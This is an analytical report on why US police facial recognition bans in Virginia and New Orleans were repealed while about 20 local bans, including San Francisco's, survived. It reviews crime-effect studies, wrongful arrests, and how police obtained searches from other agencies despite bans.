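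Virginia's legislature relaxed the ban in March 2022, eight months after it took effect. Insurance Journal's *Virginia Lawmakers Approve Relaxing Ban on Facial Recognition Technology* (2022) reported that police could use the software to identify victims, witnesses, unidentified bodies and anyone they reasonably suspected of a crime. The new law, which took effect on July 1, barred live surveillance and did not let officers rely on a match as probable cause for a warrant. Misuse could be a misdemeanour.

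The 2022 law that replaced Virginia's ban, Senate Bill 741, has lasted much longer than the ban did. In November 2025 the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services published an analysis of police use of facial recognition that the law required, and departments still had to publish figures on their use every year.

### What the companies wanted

Scott Surovell, the Democratic state senator who sponsored Senate Bill 741, told Reuters that company lobbyists came prepared in 2022 to advance a bill that better balanced individual liberties with the needs of investigators. Developers had little chance to comment on the 2021 ban before it passed. Aird, who had left the legislature by then, said the companies wanted a model they could use to defeat bans across the country. She said of the new law, "It's progress, but I don't know."

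Aird had an obvious reason to blame the companies for undoing her law. Surovell did not, and a sponsor would not usually want to exaggerate lobbyists' contribution to a bill. Their agreement is therefore fairly good evidence that the companies took part, but weaker evidence that the ban would have survived without their involvement.

The companies had plenty to gain. State and local governments in the United States spend $124 billion a year on policing, though only part of that goes on technology. Clearview particularly needed police customers because it had settled a privacy lawsuit in May 2022 by agreeing not to sell its main system to the American private sector. The Security Industry Association, whose members include Clearview, Idemia and Motorola Solutions, praised Virginia's replacement as the country's strictest set of rules for police use. That praise makes sense if the association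 was comparing it with other licences. Even a strict licence lets its members sell to police, which a ban would prevent.

The evidence of company lobbying is much weaker in New Orleans. The city's police sent their facial recognition requests to the state instead of buying the technology, so no vendor had a contract with them at stake. A vendor might still have welcomed the repeal as an example to other cities. The main advocates of repeal were the police, the mayor and civic groups. Their campaigning was also lobbying, so the New Orleans case does not separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of crime.

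### Better test scores

Supporters of repeal could also point to the software's improved results in federal tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Virginia's law made good results in these tests a requirement. Police could use only a product that had scored at least 98% in one or more of them, with minimal variation between demographic groups. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) said Virginia would be the first state to require a NIST evaluation.

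A high test score does not guarantee that police searches are accurate. Because one test was enough, a developer could rely on its best result, and a blurred frame from a shop camera may be much harder to match than the test pictures. Washington state, by contrast, requires agencies to test the software "in operational conditions". Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, objected to focusing on the software at all and compared it to tackling police brutality by "checking the gun isn't racist".

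Federal agencies also disagreed. In April 2022 the Department of Homeland Security published tests that found little variation in accuracy by skin tone or gender. The same month the General Services Administration, which oversees federal contractors, reported that major tools had disproportionately failed to match African Americans. Neither report can explain Virginia's decision, because the legislature had approved its bill in March.

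The improvement in accuracy probably made repeal easier to defend, but it does less to explain the timing, because accuracy in NIST's tests had been improving for years, including while cities were passing bans. In New Orleans, opponents still called the software biased in July 2022, and the sponsors mainly answered that the police needed help with violent crime.

### New people in office

The sponsors of both bans had left by the time lawmakers reconsidered them. Williams had become district attorney in New Orleans, and Aird had lost her seat in the November 2021 election. This matches the finding in *After Enactment* about federal programmes whose backers lose power.

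Only two of the seven New Orleans council members in July 2022, Moreno and Giarrusso, had been there for the vote in December 2020. Moreno missed the repeal vote, and Giarrusso voted for the ban and then for its repeal. New members cast the other three votes for repeal and both votes against it. Cantrell and Ferguson were in office throughout. The police had tried to delay the ban in 2020, when killings were already rising, but the council refused. In 2022 the council agreed to lift it. Either the worsening violence or the change in membership could explain the difference. Both happened between the votes, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

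Elections changed more in Virginia. In January 2022, Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, succeeded Ralph Northam, the Democratic governor who had signed the ban, and Republicans also took control of the House. Democrats kept the Senate, so Republicans could not have replaced the ban without Democratic votes. The new governor may have made repeal easier, but nearly all Republican legislators had voted for the ban and a Democrat sponsored its replacement, so this was not simply one party undoing the other's work.

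### Whether the bans passed too quickly

Another explanation is that lawmakers passed these bans hastily after the 2020 protests and later reconsidered. This partly fits Virginia. Aird introduced her bill on January 12, 2021, and it became law in under three months, with little input from the companies it affected. The nearly unanimous votes may have reflected broad agreement that Norfolk detectives should not have been using the software in secret, but little agreement on what should happen next.

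New Orleans moved more slowly. The council worked on its ordinance for most of 2020, delayed it several times, and passed it six months after the largest protests and one month after The Lens revealed what the police had been doing. The protests probably helped, but the more immediate cause was the discovery that officials had misled the public. Anger at being misled can fade once the practice is public, especially if the police promise to keep records.

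The votes in both places also suggest that a large majority does not protect a ban from repeal. Virginia's ban passed with almost no opposition in the legislature and lasted a year. It was repealed sooner after taking effect than the New Orleans ban, even though it was a state statute and had more veto players to protect it than a city ordinance did.

A more promising explanation is that both bans took away something the police already had. New Orleans detectives had been sending requests to the state since at least 2018, and Norfolk's detectives had been running searches too. They could tell lawmakers what they had lost, which a department that had never used the software could not do. Testing this properly would require knowing which other departments had the technology before their cities banned it, and the secrecy that led to these two bans also makes that hard to find out.

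### Vermont's narrower retreat

In 2021, Vermont's legislature added an exception for child sexual exploitation to the state's moratorium and left the rest in place. A rise in murders or robberies does not explain an exception this narrow, although Insurance Journal presented the change as part of the same national retreat.

The victims involved help explain the exception. Few legislators want to defend a rule that might keep the police from identifying an abused child, even if they strongly object to the technology in other cases. Vermont's single exception addressed that objection and left opponents of the moratorium with less sympathetic cases to campaign on. Virginia and New Orleans, whose bans had no exception for any kind of victim, each ended up with a long list of permitted uses. The narrow exception might therefore have helped the rest of Vermont's rule survive, although it could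 also have given the police a precedent for requesting more exceptions.

### How much of this was crime

Crime was the main public argument for repeal in New Orleans. The police and the mayor said they needed the software to solve violent crimes, and the council limited its use to a list of such crimes. The rise in killings probably made repeal more likely. But killings rose across most of the United States in 2020 and 2021, including in Portland, Oregon, and Minneapolis, which kept their bans. So a rise in killings was not enough by itself to end a ban.

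Killings also rose in Virginia, and legislators there could hardly have ignored them. But Surovell's and Aird's explanations concern the companies, the needs of investigators and the terms of use. Virginia's list of permitted uses also extends well beyond violent crime and includes identifying witnesses and bodies in morgues. If crime had been falling, the companies would still have had a reason to seek a replacement for the 2021 law, and that law would still have left room for the legislature to write one. On this evidence, crime was probably the strongest pressure in New Orleans, while in Virginia it helped a change that organized interests already wanted.

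## Whether facial recognition reduces crime

The campaign to repeal New Orleans's ban on police facial recognition assumed that the ban made residents less safe. Only a few researchers have tested that assumption, and their results conflict.

Facial recognition could reduce crime in two ways. It might help detectives identify more offenders, some of whom would otherwise have committed further crimes. It might also deter people who expect a camera to identify them, but only if they know that the police have the software. Clearance rates (the share of reported crimes that police solve, usually by arrest) should show whether detectives are identifying more offenders. Crime rates should reflect both effects.

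Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime in cities that adopted a policy with the change over the same period in cities that did not. The gap between the two changes is the estimated effect of the policy, assuming that crime would otherwise have moved in parallel in both groups.

### Cities that adopted the software

The most favourable evidence comes from *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025), which covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. The study used differences in when police departments adopted the software to estimate its effects. It found lower rates of homicide and felony violence after adoption, with no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent offences. The abstract does not give the size of these effects, which a council would need to know to weigh them against the risks.

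The reductions were greater in cities that adopted the software earlier. The study suggests that the benefits grow over time, which is plausible because databases get larger and detectives gain experience. But the software of the early 2000s was far less accurate than today's. Departments that bought it then were probably also quick to buy cameras and crime-mapping tools, so it is hard to separate the software's effect from theirs. The study's checks for parallel trends reduce this concern, but they can't rule out that departments adopted several reforms at the same time.

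It also measures the effect of police gaining the software, and losing it may not have the opposite effect. San Francisco's ban, the oldest, was only 19 months old when the data ended.

*Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, by Johnson, Johnson and colleagues, conflicts with the finding about race. It compared 1,136 cities using 2016 data and found larger racial disparities where police used the software, with higher arrest rates for Black people and lower rates for white people. A single year of data can't show whether those disparities existed before police adopted the software. The 268-city study has the advantage of following cities over time, but its finding covers only violent offences.

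A University of Chicago thesis by Gao compared Chicago, whose police adopted facial recognition in 2013, with Milwaukee. Adoption was associated with less motor vehicle theft, but Gao found no association with the seven other types of crime examined, including homicide and robbery. Because the study compared only two cities, any other change in either one could distort the result.

### Cities that banned it

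Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found a statistically significant fall in clearance rates after full bans, with similar effects across races and genders. This is the most direct support for repeal, because police say they use the software to solve crimes. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall, but it doesn't show that the fall was large, and the abstract gives neither an effect size nor a sample.

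Kim and Joo treat the uniform fall as a challenge to the belief that the technology is biased, but a general shortage of detectives would also produce a uniform fall. A sharper test would compare crimes that cameras often record, such as shop robberies, with crimes in which the victim usually knows the offender, such as domestic assault. Losing the software should make robberies harder to solve but have little effect on solving domestic assaults.

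The number of searches also limits how much effect a ban could have. Detroit police used facial recognition about 100 times in 2023, judging by figures from the local news site BridgeDetroit. The city has thousands of violent crimes a year, so even if every search had solved a case, the overall clearance rate would have risen only slightly. Miami's police used it more, running 2,500 searches that led to at least 186 arrests, according to a Washington Post investigation summarized by the AI Incident Database. A ban there might measurably reduce arrests, depending on how many of those people the police would have caught anyway.

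*Facing the Facts* (Taliaferro, 2025), an undergraduate thesis at the University of Virginia, compared crime reports from 2017 to 2023 in eight Massachusetts municipalities that banned facial recognition and 285 that did not. It estimated that a ban led to 4.2 more incidents of property damage per 100,000 people a month. The 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 0.7 to an increase of 9.2, so the data are also consistent with no effect. Of the 12 categories of crime tested, only property damage was statistically significant even at the 10% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 12 tests. The categories did not include homicide, the crime that dominated the debate in New Orleans.

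Other versions of the analysis gave contradictory results. Across 14 cities nationwide, robbery was higher by the equivalent of 2.8 per 100,000 people a month in the 30 days after a ban than in the 30 days before. When Taliaferro applied a different method to the monthly Massachusetts data, robbery fell by 3.3. Both results passed a strict significance test, but bans are unlikely to have caused both.

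Some of the problems are in the data. The thesis gives two dates for Springfield's ban, more than 11 months apart, which could ruin a comparison of the days just before and after it. The national sample includes Seattle because the surrounding county had a ban, although the city had not banned its own police from using the software. In Massachusetts, four of the eight municipalities with bans had no recorded use of the software beforehand, and banning unused software should not affect crime.

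Taliaferro concluded that police should stop using facial recognition until better evidence appears. That may be sensible, but the thesis does not rule out that bans increase crime. Its interval for all property crime together runs from about 12 fewer incidents per 100,000 people a month to 16 more, which is consistent with either a real decrease or a real increase.

### What else changed in 2020

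Most bans passed between mid-2019 and the end of 2021. Killings rose sharply in those years, perhaps most in the kinds of cities that passed bans. *Police-involved deaths and the impact on homicide rates in the post-Ferguson era* examined 44 American cities where people had protested over a death involving the police. The homicide rate rose by an average of 25.7% afterwards. If protests lead to both a ban and a rise in killings, the ban will appear to increase killings even if it has no effect.

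A study that began later could make the opposite mistake. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime trends in U.S. cities* reports that homicides in the cities it tracks were 25% lower in 2025 than in 2019. Anyone who compared 2021 with 2025 in a city with a ban would probably find fewer homicides and could wrongly credit the ban.

Difference-in-differences removes the effect of a shock that hits every city equally, but not of one that hits the cities with bans harder. The 268-city study is the least exposed to this problem, because 2020 is only the last of its 24 years. Kim and Joo's result is much more exposed. The share of murders that police solved fell nationally in 2020, so their finding depends on whether the comparison cities had similar protests and lost similar numbers of officers.

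Taliaferro tried to exclude the pandemic's effects by ending some of the analysis in March 2020, but by then only four of the eight Massachusetts bans had passed, and the oldest had been in place for nine months. In the full data, property crime moved in parallel in the two groups before the first ban, but that does not show that Boston and Aquinnah, an island town of a few hundred people, would have responded similarly to the events of 2020.

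Other police reforms make it even harder to isolate the effect of a ban. Massachusetts overhauled its policing law at the end of 2020, and statewide limits on facial recognition took effect in July 2021, so the rules also changed in municipalities without bans. Baltimore restricted facial recognition in August 2021 but exempted the police. Its homicide rate fell by roughly 60% between 2022 and 2025. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* attributes part of the decline to a programme that concentrated policing and social services on the small group of people thought to be driving gun violence. A researcher who overlooked this programme and the police exemption could easily attribute the decline to a ban.

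None of the three main studies can cleanly separate the effect of a ban from other changes at the time. The 268-city study comes closest to isolating an effect of the software, but it did not cover bans.

### Live cameras in Britain

British police figures on live facial recognition have some of the same weaknesses. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, crime fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. Police made more than 170 arrests. The announcement mentions no comparison area, so the fall might have happened without the cameras.

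Essex Police commissioned University of Cambridge researchers to examine, among other things, whether its live facial recognition deployments affected crime. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reports that the researchers found no noticeable impact during or after a deployment. The group opposes the technology, but the police force that commissioned the research presumably hoped for a better result. We could infer little about retrospective searches from the effect of live cameras.

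### Wrongful arrests

American police have wrongly arrested at least 16 people after false facial recognition matches. Yu and Wessler named 14 of them for the ACLU in April 2026, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*. In June the ACLU of Florida described another, a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail in a Jacksonville case and lost his job, his home and custody of his children. The national ACLU put the total at 15 that month in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026).

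The 16th is Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective proceed in November 2026, holding that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on an AI system's conclusion. The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio says in his complaint that matches were already only leads under the department's own policy.

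More errors usually follow after the software returns its candidates. Because the software searches for similar faces, an innocent candidate is likely to resemble the suspect. If detectives then put that person's photograph in a line-up with people who look less like the suspect, a witness may well pick the innocent person. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to such line-ups. Police also missed obvious differences. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her, and Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for.

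Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank fraud in Maryland, where she had never been. A bank investigator had sent a picture of the suspect to a national email list for police and private investigators, and someone on it ran a search and replied with her name. Yu and Wessler say the police concealed their reliance on facial recognition when they applied for a warrant.

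A ban covering only police searches might not have helped Williams, because the police may not have run the search. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a match by a casino's own system. To prevent cases like these, a ban would also have to cover information police get from other people's searches. None of the 16 arrests appears to have involved a police force under a ban at the time, but bans cover so few Americans that this is weak evidence that they prevent wrongful arrests.

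### Why both harms are hard to count

The known wrongful arrests are probably an undercount. OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) notes that limited disclosure requirements leave the full extent unknown. Miami police disclosed their use of facial recognition to fewer than 7% of the people they arrested. Someone who pleads guilty to a lesser charge, or whose case ends quietly, may never learn that a false match led to their arrest.

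Cases also take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, but the ACLU added her case to its list only in 2026. The ACLU's count rose from seven in April 2024 to 14 two years later, partly because people discovered older cases. Tallies also differ by source, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026.

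Even a complete count of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate without the number of arrests that began with a match. It also would not show the software's net effect, because witnesses pick out innocent people without software too, and a correct match can clear a suspect whom detectives would otherwise have charged. A ban might therefore prevent some wrongful arrests and cause others.

Records of the benefits are just as poor. Detroit's police told BridgeDetroit that they had no data on how often facial recognition had led to an arrest or a conviction. The benefits lost under a ban are even harder to record, because police never ran the searches that might have produced them.

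### What a ban can say in its own defence

A council can repeal a ban without knowing that the ban raises crime, as New Orleans did, and many people find the police's faith in the software plausible. In a Pew Research Center survey that Taliaferro cites, 46% of American adults thought police use of facial recognition was a good idea and 27% thought it was a bad one. Police chiefs can strengthen that belief by crediting the software when crime falls. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that London's police commissioner gave the technology part of the credit for the city's record-low murder rate in 2025.

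Supporters of a ban have little evidence to answer claims that facial recognition reduces crime, because police working under a ban have no searches to report. The best figures on the software's usefulness in New Orleans come from after the repeal, when 13 searches led to no arrests. The searches produced possible identities in only five cases, two of them bad matches, according to Biometric Update. These results would have made the case for repeal look weaker if the council had known them in July 2022.

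A ban could still require some measurement. Before it takes effect, the council could make the police publish how many facial recognition searches they ran in previous years and how many arrests and convictions followed. Afterwards, detectives could log each serious case in which they had a usable picture of an unknown suspect and no other lead. An outside researcher could then compare clearance rates for those crimes with rates in similar cities. Someone independent would need to check the log, because the police would have an incentive to overstate how much the ban had hindered them.

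Measurement could also hurt the ban's supporters. If Kim and Joo are right, good records would show that the ban leaves crimes unsolved, which would give the police a stronger argument for repeal than they had in New Orleans.

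## Bans that stayed in force, and how police got around them

Between 2019 and 2021, at least 21 American cities, towns and counties barred their own police from using facial recognition, with no end date. New Orleans is the only one known to have repealed its ban. The table lists these bans by the date of the main vote. It leaves out temporary rules and rules that exempted the police, such as Baltimore's.

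| Place | Passed | Form | Exceptions and gaps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Ordinance | Unsolicited results; features built into devices; arguably police drones and street cameras | Amended, still in force |
| Somerville, Massachusetts | June 2019 | Ordinance | – | No known repeal |
| Oakland, California | July 2019 | Ordinance | Unsolicited results | In force in 2024 |
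| Berkeley, California | October 2019 | Ordinance | Unsolicited results | In force in 2024 |
| Brookline, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Town by-law | – | No known repeal |
| Northampton, Massachusetts | December 2019 | Ordinance | Results from outsiders, according to its police chief | No known repeal |
| Alameda, California | December 2019 | Council policy | Other governments' systems | In force in 2024 |
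| Cambridge, Massachusetts | January 2020 | Ordinance | – | No known repeal |
| Austin, Texas | June 2020 | Council resolution | Some exceptions for information from searches | In force in 2024 |
| Boston | June 2020 | Ordinance | Other agencies' results | No known repeal |
| Santa Cruz, California | June 2020 | Ordinance | – | In force in 2024 |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | July 2020 | Ordinance | Other police forces' results | No known repeal |
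| Portland, Maine | August 2020 | Ordinance, then voter initiative | – | No known repeal |
| Jackson, Mississippi | August 2020 | Ordinance | – | In force in 2024 |
| Portland, Oregon | September 2020 | Ordinance | Use needed to comply with other laws | No known repeal |
| Pittsburgh | September 2020 | Ordinance | Other governments' systems | No known repeal |
| Madison, Wisconsin | December 2020 | Ordinance | Results from agencies and businesses | No known repeal |
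| New Orleans | December 2020 | Ordinance | Unsolicited results | Repealed July 2022 |
| Minneapolis | February 2021 | Ordinance | – | No known repeal |
| King County, Washington | June 2021 | Ordinance | – | No known repeal |
| Bellingham, Washington | November 2021 | Voter initiative | – | No known repeal |

A dash means only that the table lists no exception; the ban itself may still contain some. "No known repeal" is weaker evidence than a check of the current code, because a small town can change a law without much coverage. According to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others to do*, the Security Industry Association found bans in 21 cities or counties in 2024. The table's 20 surviving bans and Anchorage's later one also make 21, which gives some reassurance, although the association may have counted different places.

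### One repeal in 133 years

The 21 bans have been in force for a combined 133 years, counting from each vote to the start of December 2026. One was repealed in that time, a rate of 0.75% a year. At that rate, a ban would have about a 7% chance of repeal within ten years.

A single repeal is very little to estimate from. If repeals happen independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.02% to 4.2% a year. At the higher rate, councils would have repealed about 5.6 bans on average over the 133 years, and there would have been only a 2.5% chance of seeing one repeal or none. At the lower rate, the expected number is 0.025, and there would have been only a 2.5% chance of seeing any repeal. About a third of bans would be gone within ten years at the higher rate, and almost none at the lower one.

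The estimate stays well inside this range under other ways of counting. Ending the count in May 2024, around the time of the industry count, leaves 81 years in force and raises the rate to 1.2%, with an upper limit of 6.9%. If Virginia's 2021 law is considered a ban, there are two repeals in 134 years, a rate of 1.5% with an interval from 0.2% to 5.4%.

The true uncertainty is probably greater, because repeals are not independent. Killings rose in most of these cities at the same time, and cities also borrowed from each other, as when the City of Berkeley (2019) cited San Francisco's ordinance in the papers for its own. Another national rise in crime could bring several repeals at once. The record is still enough to show that local bans don't usually collapse within a few years, but one repeal is too little evidence to tell whether they last longer than licences.

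### One ordinance, two kinds of rule

San Francisco's 2019 ordinance banned facial recognition and required approval for other surveillance tools. This allows a closer comparison, because the ban and the approval rule faced the same police, supervisors and voters. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that Aaron Peskin, the supervisor who wrote the ordinance, thought there were valid reasons to use licence plate readers and security cameras but wanted the public to know how departments used them.

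The ban changed little for the city's police, who had stopped testing facial recognition in 2017. At the Board meeting, a police representative complained about the workload and said the department would need two to four more employees to comply with the ordinance. The case is consistent with those of New Orleans and Virginia, which suggest that bans are less likely to last when detectives already rely on the software.

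The ban as first written would have covered ordinary phones that unlock by recognizing their owner's face, so the Board soon had to amend it. The December 2019 amendment lets departments own devices with built-in facial recognition as long as they don't use that feature.

The approval process took far more work to maintain. The Board did not adopt its first policy for a surveillance tool until July 2021. The San Francisco Controller's Office, in *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), found that the city had approved 53 policies by August 2024. But 31 tools that departments already had in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The ordinance let departments keep using such tools until the Board made a decision, so they lost nothing by delaying.

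One full-time employee administered the whole process. A device that anonymously counts people entering a park went through the same steps as a drone. Departments also had to report each year on whether their tools worked, but some reports contained almost nothing. The Fire Department wrote only that its drone "technology has been used according to policy."

San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff could avoid the process by certifying that it would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions, and between them they had exempted 48 technologies. The Controller's Office gives facial recognition software as an example of the technologies at both offices. The ban is subject to the same clause that protects these two officials' legal powers, so even there it may not bind everyone in law enforcement.

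### What Proposition E did to the ban

In March 2024 voters approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. It had 60% of the vote in an early count reported by California Globe. The measure let the police start using a new surveillance tool before the Board had approved a policy for it. Mission Local (2024) reported that it also took police drones and fixed street cameras out of the surveillance chapter of the code "altogether". Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Public Safety Camera Ordinance*, the police chief can now approve a street camera after holding a community meeting. Previously the Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, had to approve it.

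The measure did not repeal the facial recognition ban, but the chapter containing the ban no longer applies to drones and street cameras. The Controller's Office therefore concluded that police drones used in vehicle pursuits may include facial recognition. The local news site SFist came to the same conclusion.

The text can also support the opposite view, because the ban begins with "Notwithstanding the provisions of this Chapter 19B", which suggests that it overrides everything else in the chapter, including the new exemption. The San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024) also makes police use of technology "subject to the City's policies to protect privacy and civil liberties". But the exemption is from the entire chapter, and a clause within the chapter can hardly override it if the chapter does not apply.

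If the Controller's Office is right, the same reasoning should apply to street cameras, because Proposition E exempts them in nearly the same words. The police could then argue for live facial recognition on fixed cameras, which even some permissive governments forbid. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who helped pay for the Proposition E campaign, told Mission Local that he did not want a camera network like London's or New York's, but his view does not limit what the text allows.

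Until January 1, 2027, Proposition E also requires at least eight of the Board's 11 votes to amend the new rules on police technology and street cameras. An ordinary ordinance needs only six, so for almost three years it has been harder to tighten these rules than it would have been to repeal the ban.

### The approval rules after 2024

The approval process kept weakening after the vote. In December 2024, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors unanimously passed amendments sponsored by Peskin himself. Departments now write their own surveillance policies, which the city's technology committee used to do, and they report every two years instead of annually. They no longer have to describe how often they share data with outside bodies. The amendments tightened a few requirements, including one that departments describe each policy violation with its date and location. They did not change the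 wording of the facial recognition ban.

San Francisco police began a pilot in October 2024 with devices that shoot a GPS tag onto a fleeing car. The Board of Supervisors approved the policy for the devices about 17 months later, in April 2026, by nine votes to one. Under the changed process, a vote against the policy would not have been enough to stop the police, who could keep using the tags unless the Board passed an ordinance disapproving it.

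The police did not need an ordinance to chase a car with a drone, but other departments still need permission in advance. Two months after the vote on GPS tags, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors considered an ordinance to let the Department of Public Works use its drones to find illegally dumped rubbish.

In July 2026 the Board voted seven to four to cut the city's audits of surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. The change was part of a 362-page ordinance that removed reporting requirements throughout the city's code. City staff had worked with a Stanford lab that used AI to find redundant provisions. Supervisor Myrna Melgar said she had relied on the AI model Claude to understand the changes, Mission Local (2026) reported. Supervisor Jackie Fielder objected that frequent audits were crucial to civil liberties. The report of the vote mentions no change to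 the ban.

Voters and supervisors weakened the approval process for the police three times between 2024 and 2026, while the facial recognition ban stayed in force on paper. This supports the argument that a complete ban is easier to defend than a rule that allows some use. Each change to the approval process could be described as a reduction in paperwork, but nobody could have described lifting the ban that way.

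The comparison favours bans less than it first appears to. Proposition E gave the police the drones and cameras they wanted, so they had less reason to put political effort into facial recognition. If the drone exemption does cover facial recognition, voters also weakened the ban without deciding on it directly. The police could also sometimes get someone else to run a search, which made the ban easier to tolerate.

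### Searches by other agencies

In 2020, San Francisco police sent out a bulletin with a photograph of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the picture through facial recognition software and replied with a name. The police said that several officers had already recognized the man. "The worst thing I can do is hold onto a potential match," the centre's director, Mike Sena, told The Markup. He said the centre ran a search whenever it was asked to identify someone and was outside the city's jurisdiction.

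A police spokesman promised that the department would not use such identifications in future. But a Washington Post investigation in 2024 found that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the ban. Some requests went to the regional centre and others to police in neighbouring Daly City. None produced a match, according to the department's summary for the supervisors. The 2020 gun case was apparently not among these five, because the centre returned a name in that case. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reports six admitted breaches, most of which the police blamed on two officers.

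The department admitted that the searches broke the ban, but it faced no consequences. Its spokesman said the officers had acted without authorization, but he would not say whether the department had disciplined them, SFist reported.

The city's former district attorney, Chesa Boudin, suspected that the problem was wider, and said the police sent bulletins with suspects' faces as an unspoken request for other departments to run a search. The spokesman called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". Both could be partly right, because the regional centre searches whenever it gets a request for an identification, so an officer who sends it a bulletin may get a facial recognition result without asking for one.

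The ordinance allows police to receive a facial recognition result by accident if they did not "request or solicit" it and they log it. The dispute therefore depends on whether sending a bulletin counts as soliciting a search when the sender knows the recipient will run one. If it doesn't, detectives can get many of the benefits of facial recognition without breaking the ban.

Austin's police went further in their 13 requests to neighbouring Leander. Officers wrote directly to David Wilson of the Leander police, who ran the faces through his department's Clearview AI account and usually emailed back the results. Clearview forbids police customers to share their accounts, but Wilson shared only the results. Austin's city council said it had not known about the complaint.

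These numbers are still small. San Francisco's police admitted to about one search a year over five years, while police in Detroit, a smaller city, ran about 100 in 2023 alone. Unless the records leave out most searches, both bans greatly reduced police use of the technology. The records are weak evidence, though, because they depend on officers documenting their own violations. According to EFF, which had requested documents about face recognition and the regional centre, San Francisco's public records appeals body also ruled unanimously that the police had not responded adequately.

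### Loopholes that councils wrote in

The searches in San Francisco and Austin broke the cities' rules, but some councils allowed police to use other agencies' results from the start. The Markup reviewed 17 bans in early 2021 and found six cities where officials said police could still receive information from facial recognition. Pittsburgh's ban does not affect databases and software that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." The bans in Boston, Madison and Alameda had similar exemptions.

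The cities differed on whose facial recognition results the police could use. Easthampton's police said they could accept evidence from another law enforcement agency but not from a business. In Madison, a police spokesman said officers could use facial recognition that businesses provided, although the city government could not use it itself. A shop there that runs its own system can give the police a name, as the casino in Reno did.

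Northampton's police chief thought the department could accept facial recognition results from agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the ACLU disagreed, because the city's ban forbids officials to spend any resources, including staff time, on the technology. "There are no carve-outs in the law," he said. The police will probably act on their chief's interpretation unless a court or the council corrects it.

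A city council has no power over the FBI or a regional intelligence centre, but the city's detectives work with both. The council can forbid its own officers to request searches or act on the results, but then they may have to ignore a name that the FBI has already found. Charlie Baker, then governor of Massachusetts, argued after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol that such cases showed why police needed access to the technology.

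Loopholes may also help a ban survive. A police chief who can ask the FBI for help with a murder has less reason to demand repeal, and the council can still tell residents that it banned the technology. But loopholes can't be the whole explanation, because New Orleans also let its police use results they hadn't requested, and it still repealed its ban.

### Who can enforce a ban

Secure Justice, a non-profit that campaigns for oversight of surveillance, sued San Francisco in July 2024. Its director, Brian Hofer, had helped draft the ordinance. The group says the police violated the ban by sending searches to Daly City and the regional centre, and used the technology more than they admit. It also accuses them of withholding 42 surveillance policies for four years. Hofer puts the total at 60 or more violations.

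The Controller's Office has since confirmed part of this complaint, that the police had tools without approved policies, although it counted 22 such tools. The claim about facial recognition is harder to prove because most of the evidence is in the records of the police and the agencies that helped them. In 2026, Hofer told 48 Hills that his group was still suing the city over the ban (*What happened to SF's privacy culture?*).

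Anyone who wants to sue under the ordinance must first give the city notice. 48 Hills' *A move to undermine SF's law that controls police surveillance* explains that there is no case if the department corrects the violation within 30 days. This works well for a missing document, which the police can write and submit, but badly for a face search, because nobody can undo it and the person whose face the police searched will probably never find out. EFF and the ACLU brought an earlier case in 2020 over police use of a business district's cameras during the George Floyd protests, but the court threw it out and they lost on appeal.

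People who win such lawsuits can recover their legal costs from the city. In September 2025, Supervisor Matt Dorsey and two colleagues introduced a bill to end this. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Dorsey called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous" and accused the people who wrote it of a "legislate-and-litigate" scheme. He had a point about the conflict of interest, since a group that helped write the law could benefit financially if the city failed to follow it.

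EFF replied that many civil rights, labour and environmental laws award costs in this way because few residents can afford to sue a city. As an example of what happens without such a provision, it said San Francisco's police knowingly ignored a California law that requires police to get approval from elected officials before acquiring military equipment, including drones. Removing the award of costs would make violations cheaper but leave the ban's wording intact, so it would not count as a repeal.

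No city office checks compliance with the ordinance as a whole. The Controller's Office found that departments report complaints against themselves, and that the Board and the public have no other way to learn about them. Since the July 2026 change, an outside audit may come only once in five years.

### Drafting that closes the gaps

Bans that cover only buying or running the software still let police have someone else run a search for them. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* therefore makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or "any information obtained from" it. Under that wording, an Austin detective would break the rule by opening Wilson's email, no matter who ran the search.

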